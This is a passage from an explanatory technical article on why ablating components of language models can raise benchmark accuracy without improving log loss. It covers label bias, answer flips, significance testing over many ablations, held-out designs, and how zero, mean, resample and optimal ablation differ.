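On SST-2, adjusting the outputs gained 6.9 points and removal gained 7.3, so a moved threshold probably explains almost all of the gain from removal. Averaged over the 12 tests, adjustment produced only about half of that gain. The other half may reflect a real improvement in telling the items apart. However, the adjustment method did badly on some tests, such as COPA, and a better method might have matched more of the gain.

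The bias also depended on the wording of the labels. In Llama-2 7B, the MLP vectors favoured "positive" over "negative", and the model predicted "positive" more often. When the researchers changed the labels to "satisfied" and "disappointed", the vectors favoured the negative label instead. This reversal is hard to explain if the bias came from the content of the reviews. The intact model's SST-2 accuracy also varied with the choice of worked examples, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points across five choices. After the removal, the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points.

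Models can have a similar bias towards particular answer letters on multiple-choice tests. *Anchored Answers* (2024) describes MLP vectors that biased GPT-2 models towards the letter "A". Rewriting a single vector to favour the other letters gave accuracies close to 100% in several cases. This was an edit rather than an ablation, but one vector is unlikely to have held the knowledge needed for a whole test. The edit more plausibly changed which letters the models preferred.

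*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks, asking each question several times with the options in different positions. Dividing out a model's preference for particular letters made it use the letters more evenly, but it still changed its answer on almost as many questions when the options moved. Combining the model's probabilities for each order and its reverse reduced the number of these unstable questions by about a third. Correcting a letter preference can therefore raise accuracy when the correct answer is in a neglected position, without making the model's choices depend much more on what the options say.

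### A case where accuracy and margin moved apart

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) reports the closest measured case to the worked example, in three small Pythia models. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, then a fifth pair for the model to label. Some rules were based on a comparison, such as whether the pair's sum was greater than 7. Others were based on whether the sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

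Wang identified writer heads, which supported the right label, and canceller heads, which suppressed it. Zero-ablating the cancellers alone raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points and also raised the average margin, here the logit difference between the right label and the wrong one. But when Wang replaced the outputs of both groups with their averages, accuracy and average margin did not move in the same direction.

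| Rules and model | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, both groups mean-ablated | Change in average margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | 54.6% | 57.6% | −0.172 |
| Comparison, 1B | 57.6% | 59.2% | −0.337 |
| Comparison, 1.4B | 60.8% | 63.4% | −0.236 |
| Divisibility, 410M | 55.6% | 66.6% | −0.232 |
| Divisibility, 1B | 54.6% | 67.4% | −0.254 |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 56.2% | 64.4% | −0.255 |

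Accuracy rose in all six settings while the average margin fell. The smallest gains could be sampling error, since each setting had 500 prompts, but the gains on the divisibility rules are large. The margin is not a log loss, so this case is similar to the worked example but not identical. Wang gives the same explanation, that a small shift can correct one answer, while a large fall on another question lowers the average without changing that question's answer.

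Accuracy may also have risen partly because the ablated models became less able to follow the rule and more inclined to give the label for "not divisible". If all pairs of numbers and all four rules come up equally often, the sum is divisible only 29% of the time, so a model that always gave that label would score about 71%, more than any of the ablated models. Such a shift would also help explain why mean-ablating only the writers, the heads that support the right label, raised accuracy on the divisibility rules by 4.0 to 8.8 points. It can't be the whole explanation, because a shift towards the more common label would by itself have raised the average margin.

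### Listed options and the whole vocabulary

A multiple-choice score usually compares only the options on the list. Ok and colleagues, for example, take the option letter with the highest probability, even if some other token has a higher probability than any of the letters. The training loss covers the whole vocabulary. The difference between the two is easy to write down:

−ln p(right answer) = −ln(total probability of the listed options) − ln(right answer's share of that total).

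The first term on the right measures how likely the model is to produce any of the options, and the second measures how well it chooses between them. In the earlier "Mary" and "John" example, the ablation moved the two terms in opposite directions.

| | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability of "Mary" and "John" | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Loss from not naming either (nats) | 0.799 | 0.511 |
| Share of "Mary" in that total | 0.889 | 0.833 |
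| Loss from choosing between them (nats) | 0.118 | 0.182 |
| Log loss over the whole vocabulary (nats) | 0.916 | 0.693 |

A test that listed only the two names would therefore show a loss of 0.064 nats instead of a gain. Accuracy among the two names would not change, because "Mary" ranks above "John" in both models.

The gap can be much larger. If a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.0004 and each of the three wrong letters 0.0002, it gets the question right on a test that compares only those four letters. But its log loss over the whole vocabulary is 7.8 nats, and if it could write anything, it would almost certainly not write any of the four.

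The scoring method also affects how to interpret the LASER results in the last section. If a test compared only the probabilities of "Spain" and "France" after "Madrid is located in", the high probability of "the" would not lower the model's score, so some of the gain from removing part of the MLP could disappear.

### Accuracy and loss when layers are removed

Some of the best-known evidence that accuracy and loss don't always improve or worsen together comes from 2024 experiments on compressing language models. These experiments used older models such as Llama-2, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

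Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions, assuming it contributed the least. They tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-choice questions about many academic subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

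MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Next-token loss on C4, a large collection of web text, rose slowly and steadily with each removed layer, with no jump where accuracy collapsed. Judged by loss, the first removals already did some damage and the later ones were not disastrous, which MMLU accuracy alone would not show.

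This contrast appeared only after a short period of further training on C4 following the removal, which Gromov and colleagues call healing. Without healing, the loss also jumped, at about the same point as accuracy. The clearest separation of the two curves therefore comes from removal and retraining together, so it is weaker evidence about removal alone. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing smooths the loss but not the accuracy.

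They also found that accuracy does not stay flat on every test. Llama-2 70B became worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as soon as they removed any layers. They suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. If so, accuracy on MMLU stays flat partly because of what MMLU tests, and not only because of how accuracy is calculated.

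### Answers that flip in both directions

Accuracy can also stay nearly constant while many individual answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They counted flips, meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy usually changed by less than two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

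One of their 4-bit versions of Llama2-70b chat lost only 0.8 points on MMLU. Their figures imply the following changes for every 1,000 questions.

| Change after quantization | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 32 |
| Wrong to right | 24 |
| One wrong option to another | 24 |
| Net change in right answers | −8 |

About 80 answers changed, ten times the net change. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the same scheme flipped 6.1% of Llama2-7b chat's answers without changing its accuracy. Another 4-bit scheme even raised the accuracy of Yi-6b chat by 1.7 points on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, though storing numbers less precisely is unlikely to add knowledge.

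Many wrong answers become right, even though an MMLU question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For Llama2-70b chat, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when the gap is small, so 13.2% of wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of right ones. When the model's first choice is wrong, its second is also often right. In the table, half of the wrong answers that changed became right, more than the third expected by chance.

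Ok and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models when they reordered the options instead of compressing the model. The models mostly changed their answers on questions where their top two options had been close. This supports the idea that close decisions are easily changed in general, although it does not test ablation directly.

Dutta and colleagues saw the same thing when they removed layers from Llama2-13b. The share of flipped answers rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, while MMLU accuracy barely changed at first. Accuracy can therefore stay flat because corrections and new mistakes nearly cancel. If corrections slightly outnumber new mistakes, the result is an ablation gain.

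They argue that perplexity can hide changes in the same way, but their demonstration is less convincing. They added random noise to a model's log-probabilities and reported that perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the share of tokens the model would predict correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. Perplexity seems to have stayed the same only because the noisy values no longer correspond to probabilities that sum to 1. Log loss would have shown the damage if those probabilities had been rescaled, because the noise would then have raised it on average by as much as the KL divergence from the original model, which they put at 5.67 nats for the strongest noise.

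### A measure of stability

In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) removed layers from Llama2-7B without retraining it and were surprised to find that its accuracy rose on some tests. Their counts give these accuracies.

| Test | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-M (reading comprehension) | 95 | 129 | 33.1% | 35.4% |
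| Race-H (harder reading comprehension) | 305 | 353 | 35.5% | 36.9% |
| C3 (Chinese reading comprehension) | 257 | 210 | 43.8% | 41.3% |
| CHID (Chinese idioms) | 563 | 177 | 41.6% | 22.3% |

On Race-H, 25% of the right answers became wrong, but only 16% of the wrong answers became right. Accuracy still rose, by a net 48 questions, because the original model had answered many more questions wrong than right. The original model had also been less certain about the answers that changed, so the researchers suspect that the smaller model was partly guessing. The next section discusses whether the net gain is more than luck.

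They proposed a measure called stability as an alternative to accuracy. It is the share of questions that were right both before and after pruning or wrong both times, with more weight on questions where the original model was confident:

stability = (sum of exp(std) over the unchanged questions) / (sum of exp(std) over all questions).

Here std is the standard deviation of the perplexities that the original model gives to the options. On Race-H it averaged about 0.001, so every weight was close to 1.001 and the weighting had almost no effect. Stability there is effectively the share of unchanged questions, about 81%.

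A corrected answer lowers stability just as a new mistake does. Stability is therefore a suitable measure for someone who wants a smaller copy of the same model, but like KL divergence from the intact model, it cannot show an improvement.

### Is accuracy what matters in the end?

People who use a model usually see its answers and not its probabilities. Accuracy therefore matters more than log loss to someone who will use the model on questions like those in the test and always take its top answer. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the intended use closely resembles the benchmark. A person sorting film reviews, for example, would prefer 94.5% accuracy to 87.2%, whether the gain came from removing an answer bias or from understanding the reviews better.

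Other uses depend on the probabilities. Suppose a company lets the model in the worked example answer only when its confidence is at least 80%, and passes the other questions to a person. The intact model would answer two of the four questions, both correctly, while the ablated model would answer none, even though its accuracy on the four is perfect.

Longer writing also depends on more than the choice between a few options. The 4-bit Llama2-70b chat model that lost 0.8 points on MMLU fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4. Some smaller models scored slightly higher after compression. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to noise in the grading, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

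The objection also does not settle whether the component was harmful on net. As the worked example shows, a rise in accuracy does not establish that the component was raising the log loss even on the test questions, let alone the aggregate training loss.

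## Could the gain come from chance or from searching for it?

Either can produce a gain even when removing the component makes no real difference. An ablation changes some answers almost at random, and sometimes more of them change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A researcher who tries hundreds of ablations and reports the best one will probably report a lucky one. Testing the chosen ablation on new questions removes the effect of the search, and counting the changed answers shows how large a gain chance could still produce.

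### The best of many ablations

Suppose a model has 672 attention heads, and a researcher removes each one in turn and tests the model on 2,000 questions. Each removal changes whether 100 of the answers (5%) are correct, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so no head really helps or harms the model. The gains and losses mostly cancel, and their net effect has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 questions, or 0.5 percentage points of accuracy.

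If the researcher had picked one head in advance, a gain of 1.6 points would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the largest of 672 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so by chance alone the best head would show a gain of about 1.6 points and the worst would show a loss of about the same size.

The effects of real ablations are not independent, because removing different heads often changes the same close answers. This makes the heads' scores more alike, so the best score usually stands out less than in this example.

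A significance test has to allow for the number of attempts. At the usual 5% level, about 34 of the 672 useless removals would count as significant, and about half of those would be gains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which an uncorrected analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake on a language model with random weights. Without a correction, some of the model's activations correlate "significantly" with whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the 672-head example, a gain would then have to reach about 2.0 points to count as significant.

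Selection also exaggerates real gains, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose the true effects of the heads follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t, and the test adds noise with standard deviation s. For a head with a measured gain of g,

expected true gain = m + (g − m) × t²/(t² + s²).

If removing a head lowers performance by 0.5 points on average, and t and s are both 0.5, the best of 672 removals will show a gain of about 1.7 points, but its expected true gain is only about 0.6. The removed head probably does hurt performance on the task, but by much less than the measured gain.

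### Counting the answers that changed

The intact and ablated models answer the same questions, so a researcher can compare them question by question. Let c be the number of wrong answers that became right, b the number of right answers that became wrong, and n the number of questions. Then

gain = (c − b)/n

standard error if the ablation has no real effect = √(b + c)/n.

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, have no influence on the standard error apart from their share of n. McNemar's test uses only the changed answers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives its usual form:

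χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When few answers change, an exact version of the test treats each change as a coin toss. In a 20-question example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method corrects eight of the other's mistakes and makes one new mistake. Nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time.

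Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of questions ignores this information. For a model with 70% accuracy on 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, versus 0.5 points for the paired comparison in the example above. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired comparison wherever possible, because two models usually get many of the same questions wrong.

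We can now use the test to determine whether Llama2-7B really became better at reading comprehension when Chen, Hu and colleagues removed some of its layers, which the last section left open.

| Test | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-M | 129 | 95 | about 3% |
| Race-H | 353 | 305 | about 7% |
| C3 | 210 | 257 | about 3% |
| CHID | 177 | 563 | almost zero |

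The gain on Race-M is weakly significant, and the gain on Race-H is not significant. The loss on C3 is about as well supported as the gain on Race-M. These were also only some of the tests the researchers ran. The evidence that removing layers improved the model is therefore weak, although removing them clearly hurt its performance on CHID.

The Race results may be weaker still, because the test has several questions about each passage. A change that helps the model understand one passage may correct several answers, so those corrections are not independent evidence. When Miller accounted for this grouping in the scores of Anthropic's models, the standard error grew by 10% on Race-H and tripled on DROP, another reading test.

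### An early search over 96 heads

In 2019, Michel and colleagues removed heads from an English-to-French translation model and had to judge many paired comparisons at once. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a human reference from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Because BLEU does not divide translations into right and wrong, they used a paired bootstrap instead of McNemar's test. This involves redrawing the test sentences at random, with replacement, and checking how often the same model scores higher.

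The 96 heads were all in the part of the model that reads the English sentence. The eight effects significant at the 1% level were four gains of 0.15 to 0.24 BLEU points and four losses of 0.31 to 0.53. If all 96 heads were useless, chance alone would produce about one significant result, equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Four gains are hard to explain by chance, so some are probably real, but the study does not show which. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.0005, and 1,000 bootstrap samples are too few to measure one that small.

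Removing most of the other heads also raised the score slightly. By a count of the published table, BLEU rose for 71 of the 96 heads, fell for 23 and did not change for two. This does not mean that 71 heads were harming the model, because every comparison used the same score from the intact model. If the intact model happened to translate these sentences a little worse than usual, almost any small disturbance would look like an improvement.

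Michel and colleagues acknowledged that their test sets were rather small, and repeated the experiment on text from a different domain. The effects of removing each head in the two domains had a correlation above 0.5. This is good evidence that the effects are not all noise. But the correlation covers all the heads, and the few large losses may account for much of it, so it does not establish that the four gains would appear again.

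### Choosing heads on one set and testing them on another

A researcher can avoid the winner's curse by splitting the questions into two sets, searching for the best removal on the first (the discovery set), then fixing that choice and measuring its gain on the second. In the first example, removing the luckiest of the 672 useless heads would gain 1.6 points on the discovery set but, on average, nothing on the second set. Chance still affects the second measurement, but an ordinary paired test can account for it because there is only one comparison instead of hundreds.

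Nguyen and colleagues used this design in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, the October 2026 study that reported the large arithmetic gain mentioned at the beginning. They tested three models with about three billion parameters each: SmolLM3, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The tasks were Arithmetic, BoolQ (yes/no questions), HellaSwag (common sense) and MBPP (short programming problems). They followed the same steps for each model and task.

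1. They set the output of each head to zero, one head at a time, and measured accuracy on a discovery set of 374 problems for MBPP and 2,000 questions for each of the other tasks.
2. They kept the ten heads whose removal gave the best results.
3. They tested every combination of up to three of these ten heads, which makes 175 combinations.
4. They fixed the best combination and compared the ablated and intact models on a separate test set.

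Llama has 672 heads and the other two models have 576 each, so each search compared about 740 to 840 ablations. These are the results on the separate test sets.

| Task (test questions) | Model | Intact | Ablated | Gain (points) | Gain in standard errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1,000) | SmolLM3 | 70.40% | 83.50% | 13.10 | 9.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 89.50% | 90.90% | 1.40 | 1.4 |
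| | Llama-3.2 | 68.00% | 74.30% | 6.30 | 4.3 |
| BoolQ (3,270) | SmolLM3 | 82.57% | 84.92% | 2.35 | 3.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 80.21% | 82.35% | 2.14 | 3.1 |
| | Llama-3.2 | 78.72% | 81.25% | 2.54 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag (10,042) | SmolLM3 | 75.75% | 77.05% | 1.29 | 3.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 75.02% | 76.66% | 1.63 | 3.8 |
| | Llama-3.2 | 71.64% | 73.78% | 2.14 | 4.8 |
| MBPP (500) | SmolLM3 | 50.40% | 52.00% | 1.60 | 0.7 |
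| | Qwen2.5 | 60.40% | 62.20% | 1.80 | 0.8 |
| | Llama-3.2 | 47.80% | 53.00% | 5.20 | 2.3 |

The last column is an estimate, because the published results include neither error bars nor the number of answers that changed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models on the same questions. On many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models was about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy of one of them and n is the number of questions. The last column uses this formula. An ablated model shares nearly all its weights with the intact one, so fewer of their answers probably differ and the true standard errors are probably smaller. Even with this cautious estimate, eight of the 12 gains are at least three standard errors above zero.

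The largest gain is much too big to be explained by chance, however many answers changed. SmolLM3 answered 704 of 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly before the ablation and 835 after it. At most, the ablation could have corrected all 296 original mistakes and introduced 165 new ones, for 461 changes in total. Even then, the standard error of the gain would be √461, or about 21 questions, and the gain of 131 would be about six standard errors from zero.

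The same model's gain on MBPP, a net eight problems out of 500, could easily be luck. If 40 answers changed, 24 for the better and 16 for the worse, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 27% of the time. The gain would be significant at the 5% level only if no more than 12 answers changed. If 8% of answers change, as in this example, a researcher would need about 2,450 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.6 points.

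The small gains are more convincing together than separately. If none of the ablations had a real effect, the chance of all 12 differences being positive would be about 1 in 4,096, assuming that the comparisons are independent and that the researchers did not leave out unsuccessful ones. The combined result supports the claim that this kind of search tends to find helpful ablations, but it does not show that all 12 are helpful.

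Nguyen and colleagues note that they have not established how stable their results are. A different sample of discovery questions might lead to different heads or a different gain. This matters to anyone explaining what a particular head does, because several heads may have nearly the same effect and the search may pick among them by chance. The search can also miss heads that help only when removed together, since a head reaches the last ten only if removing it alone works well. Nguyen and colleagues therefore caution that a helpful ablation may exist even if the search finds none.

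The researchers also report a score for each set of heads only on the task for which the search selected it, so the 13-point gain in arithmetic could come with a loss elsewhere, as it does in the small model for which they prove their theorem. They used only zero ablation, and another replacement value might have given a different result.

### Searches with weaker protection

An earlier study of mathematical reasoning used the same 500 problems in its first experiment to search for heads whose removal helped and to measure the gain. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, zeroed individual heads in four layers of each of four models. They tested every version on those problems, reported accuracy separately for seven subjects, and highlighted the best results.

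Their most striking example is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Removing one head in layer 15 raised its accuracy on counting and probability from 63% to 79%. The published accuracies imply that this subject had only 38 problems, so the gain is six problems. Suppose a removal with no real effect has a 10% chance of changing each answer, in either direction. It would gain six or more problems about 0.3% of the time. But the experiment removed each of 48 heads in turn from this model and measured accuracy on seven subjects. Across those 336 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one result that unlikely.

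The researchers also plotted the largest gain from removing a single head, for each subject and layer. They describe these gains as consistently positive, but the best of several noisy results is usually positive. If all 12 heads in a layer were useless, and removing one had the same 10% chance of a change on each of 38 problems, the largest gain would still be about eight points on average.

The results for layer 21 of the same model suggest that luck in the intact model's score also played a part. When the layer's 12 heads were removed one at a time, 11 of the removals raised accuracy in geometry and the other left it unchanged. In number theory, eight removals lowered accuracy and only one raised it. The intact model may have been unlucky on the geometry problems and lucky on the number theory ones. This is a simpler explanation than nearly every head interfering with geometry and most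 of them helping with number theory, though that is also possible. But noise cannot explain every result in the experiment, because removing one particular head in the first layer reduced the accuracy of three models to almost zero in some subjects.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen did use separate data in the second half of their study. They trained a system on 1,500 problems to choose which heads to remove for each question, then tested it on other problems. But they counted a question as solved if any of several ablated models solved it. A group of models that make different mistakes can do well on this measure even if none of them is better than the intact model, so the result does not show that removing a given head improves reasoning.

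In a second October 2026 study, *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tried to stop language models from repeating passages of their training text word for word. They gave every head a switch and, with the model's weights frozen, trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on one part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then measured perplexity on a different part of the same benchmark.

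| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, chosen heads removed | Perplexity, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

The study removed more than half of GPT-2-XL's heads, and the model's log loss improved by about 0.10 nats per token. This is striking because so many heads were removed and because the measure is log loss rather than accuracy on a short quiz. The number of memorised passages the model reproduced from a 16-token prompt also fell, from 5,590 to 315. The random removals show that the choice of heads matters.

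Fitting noise during the search can't explain the improvement, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured the final perplexity on a separate part of the benchmark. The search did have a lot of room to fit noise. It had 1,200 switches to set, and they kept the setting that did best on any single batch of eight text sequences in 1,000 training steps, which favours a lucky batch. The separate part of the benchmark also consists of Wikipedia articles, though, so the switches may simply have adapted the model to that kind of text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro claim improved performance only on the benchmark they used to select the heads.

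A second experiment used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and had mixed results. Switches trained on LAMBADA slightly improved GPT-2-XL on both perplexity and accuracy, made Pythia-6.9B slightly worse on both, and improved only the accuracy of Pythia-2.8B. The published tables do not show how removing the heads chosen on WikiText affects results on LAMBADA, or the reverse. That comparison would have been a simple test of whether the removed heads were harmful in general or only unhelpful for encyclopedia articles.

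### What held-out data cannot remove

Held-out questions protect against luck in the choice of heads, but not against a quirk that the discovery and test questions share. Suppose a model works out 90% of sums correctly, but on a fifth of those it adds a few words that the scoring program cannot read, so its measured accuracy is 72%. If removing a head stops the extra words, accuracy rises to 90% on both sets, even though the model is no better at arithmetic. The gain would pass a paired test, and more questions of the same kind would only make the estimate of 18 points more precise.

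Sida Wang lists prompt formatting and answer extraction among the choices that can change a model's score. This is relevant to SmolLM3's 13-point gain because the discovery and test questions came from the same collection of 20,000 arithmetic problems. The study does not analyse which answers changed, so the gain could come from better calculation, answers in a more readable form, or both. On BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no, removing a bias towards one answer could also produce the same gain on the discovery and test questions.

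The discovery and test sets can also share content. If many questions come from one template, or several concern the same passage, a random split puts questions very similar to the discovery questions in the test set. An ablation that happens to suit one template will then seem to work on new questions. Keeping all questions from the same template or passage in one set prevents this, but it does not help if every template has the same quirk.

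A test set protects against selection bias only if it isn't used to make the selection. If a researcher compares 20 search methods on the test set and reports the one with the best score, that score is again partly due to luck.

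## What do zero, mean and resample ablation put in a component's place?

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output, and resample ablation with its output on another input. Later layers process the replacement as they would the original output, so none of these methods simply leaves the component out. An improvement from ablation can therefore depend on the replacement value, even if the improvement also appears on new questions.

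### Definitions

Let M(x, a) be the model's prediction on input x when a component outputs a instead of its usual h(x). The intact model's prediction is M(x, h(x)). The common methods differ only in their choice of a.

| Method | Replacement value a |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of h(X′) over the inputs X′ in a dataset |
| Resample ablation | h(X′) for one input X′, drawn at random from a dataset |
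| Optimal ablation | a\*, the constant that minimizes the average loss of M(X, a) |
| Counterfactual ablation | h(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited version of x |

Mean and resample ablation can give different results even when they use the same dataset. Mean ablation averages the activations, then runs the model once on each input. Resample ablation runs the model with many different replacements, then averages the resulting scores.

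The optimal constant has no formula, so Li and Janson, who proposed the method, find it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean and keep the model's weights fixed.

Counterfactual ablation needs an edit designed for each task. In IOI, the edit replaces the names with random ones and keeps the rest of the sentence. In a task where the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", the edit changes the first year to 1801, so nearly any ending is valid.

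Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the edited sentence shares most of its words with the original and may still contain useful information about it. Adding random noise to a component's output is also partial.

### One component under four methods

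Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no", and each answer is right half the time. Let t be +1 when "yes" is right and −1 when "no" is right. One component outputs (5, t), so its first number is always 5 and its second carries the signal. Other components carry the same signal. If the component's output is a = (a₁, a₂), the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is

d = (a₁ − 5) + 2a₂ + 2t.

The −5 is a bias in a later layer, learned during training to cancel the component's constant 5. The 2t comes from the other components.

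| Method | Replacement | d when "yes" is right | d when "no" is right | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | | 4 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | −3 | −7 | 1.525 |
| Mean | (5, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0.127 |
| Resample | (5, 1) or (5, −1) | 4 or 0 | 0 or −4 | 0.356 |
| Optimal | (5, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0.127 |

Zero ablation removes the constant along with the signal. The later bias then has nothing to cancel, so the model answers "no" to everything. Most of the damage comes from losing the constant, but a researcher might attribute it to losing the signal and conclude that the component is essential for telling the two cases apart. On the questions where "no" is right, the loss falls from 0.018 to 0.001, which suggests how a disturbance can look like an improvement.

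Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the signal. The model still answers every question correctly because the other components also carry the signal, but it is less confident.

Resample ablation puts in a value that the component actually produces. Half the time, this value has the right sign and nothing changes. The other half, it has the wrong sign and exactly cancels the signal from the other components, leaving the model with even odds.

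Mean ablation does well here partly because everything after the component is linear. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if the loss is the squared distance from the intact model's output and the later computation is linear in the component's output, with coefficients unrelated to that output. Real networks are far from linear, so the mean may be a poor choice for them.

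For example, suppose a later layer also subtracts 3(1 − a₂²) from d. This term is zero whenever a₂ is +1 or −1, so it has no effect on ordinary inputs, and removing it would not reduce the training loss. But mean ablation inserts (5, 0), a value the component never produces, and the term then subtracts 3 from d.

| Method | Average log loss, linear version | Average log loss, with the extra term |
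|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.525 | 3.001 |
| Mean | 0.127 | 0.660 |
| Resample | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Optimal | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Resampling now does better than the mean because it only uses values on which the network trained. Optimal ablation still reaches 0.127, for example with the constant (8, 0), whose first number offsets the 3 that the extra term subtracts. The component never outputs (8, 0) either, so the best constant need not be one of the component's actual outputs.

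### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two effects, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that the component was supplying. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value inserts false or inconsistent information. This can make the model treat the input as a different one. It can also give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which they have not learned to process sensibly.

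The paper illustrates the difference with a model that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If an ablation removed that information and the model responded sensibly, the model would give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Inserting the component's output for the other input removes the same information, but it makes the model certain of the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite.

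In the linear version of the yes/no example, deletion of the component's signal raises the loss by about 0.11 nats, from 0.018 to 0.127. Spoofing adds another 1.40 nats under zero ablation and another 0.23 under resample ablation.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) make a similar division. They suggest that a neuron has a default activation, usually near zero, when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Setting the neuron to any constant loses the same information, but constants further from the default should add more "noise" to the residual stream.

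### Why the optimal constant does the least damage

No total ablation can have a lower average loss than optimal ablation. The proof is short. Let g(a) be the average loss over the dataset when the component always outputs the constant a:

g(a) = average over X of the loss of M(X, a).

By definition, g(a\*) is the smallest value of g. Any total ablation replaces the component's output with some value R, which may be random but is independent of the input. For a fixed value of R, the average loss is g(R), so the average loss of the method as a whole is

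average over R of g(R) ≥ g(a\*).

The inequality holds because g(R) is never below g(a\*), so its average cannot be either. Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives the same inequality for the ablation loss gap, the amount by which ablation increases the loss.

The proof requires R to be independent of the input. If R could depend on the input, it could equal h(X), and the ablation would do no damage. The result therefore does not cover counterfactual ablation, where R does depend on the input.

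Li and Janson conclude that whenever another total method has a larger gap than the optimal constant does, the excess is spoofing. The model does better with the optimal constant even though that constant contains no more information about the input than the other replacement.

The proof also works if the loss compares predictions with the right answers, as long as the researcher chooses the constant to minimize that loss. If zero ablation lowers a model's log loss on some test, the optimal constant lowers it at least as much. But some of that gain may come from what the constant adds. For example, on a test where "yes" is usually right, a constant that pushes every answer towards "yes" would lower the loss.

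Li and Janson acknowledge two other limits. If every value of a component carries strong and specific information, there may be no neutral constant, and even the optimal one would then cause some spoofing. The optimal constant may also activate mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms, because that would waste capacity.

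### The methods compared on IOI

Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP of GPT-2 small on IOI with six methods. They scored the results by KL divergence from the intact model, a measure that cannot show an improvement. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best earlier measure of deletion where a suitable edit of the input exists.

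| Method | Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
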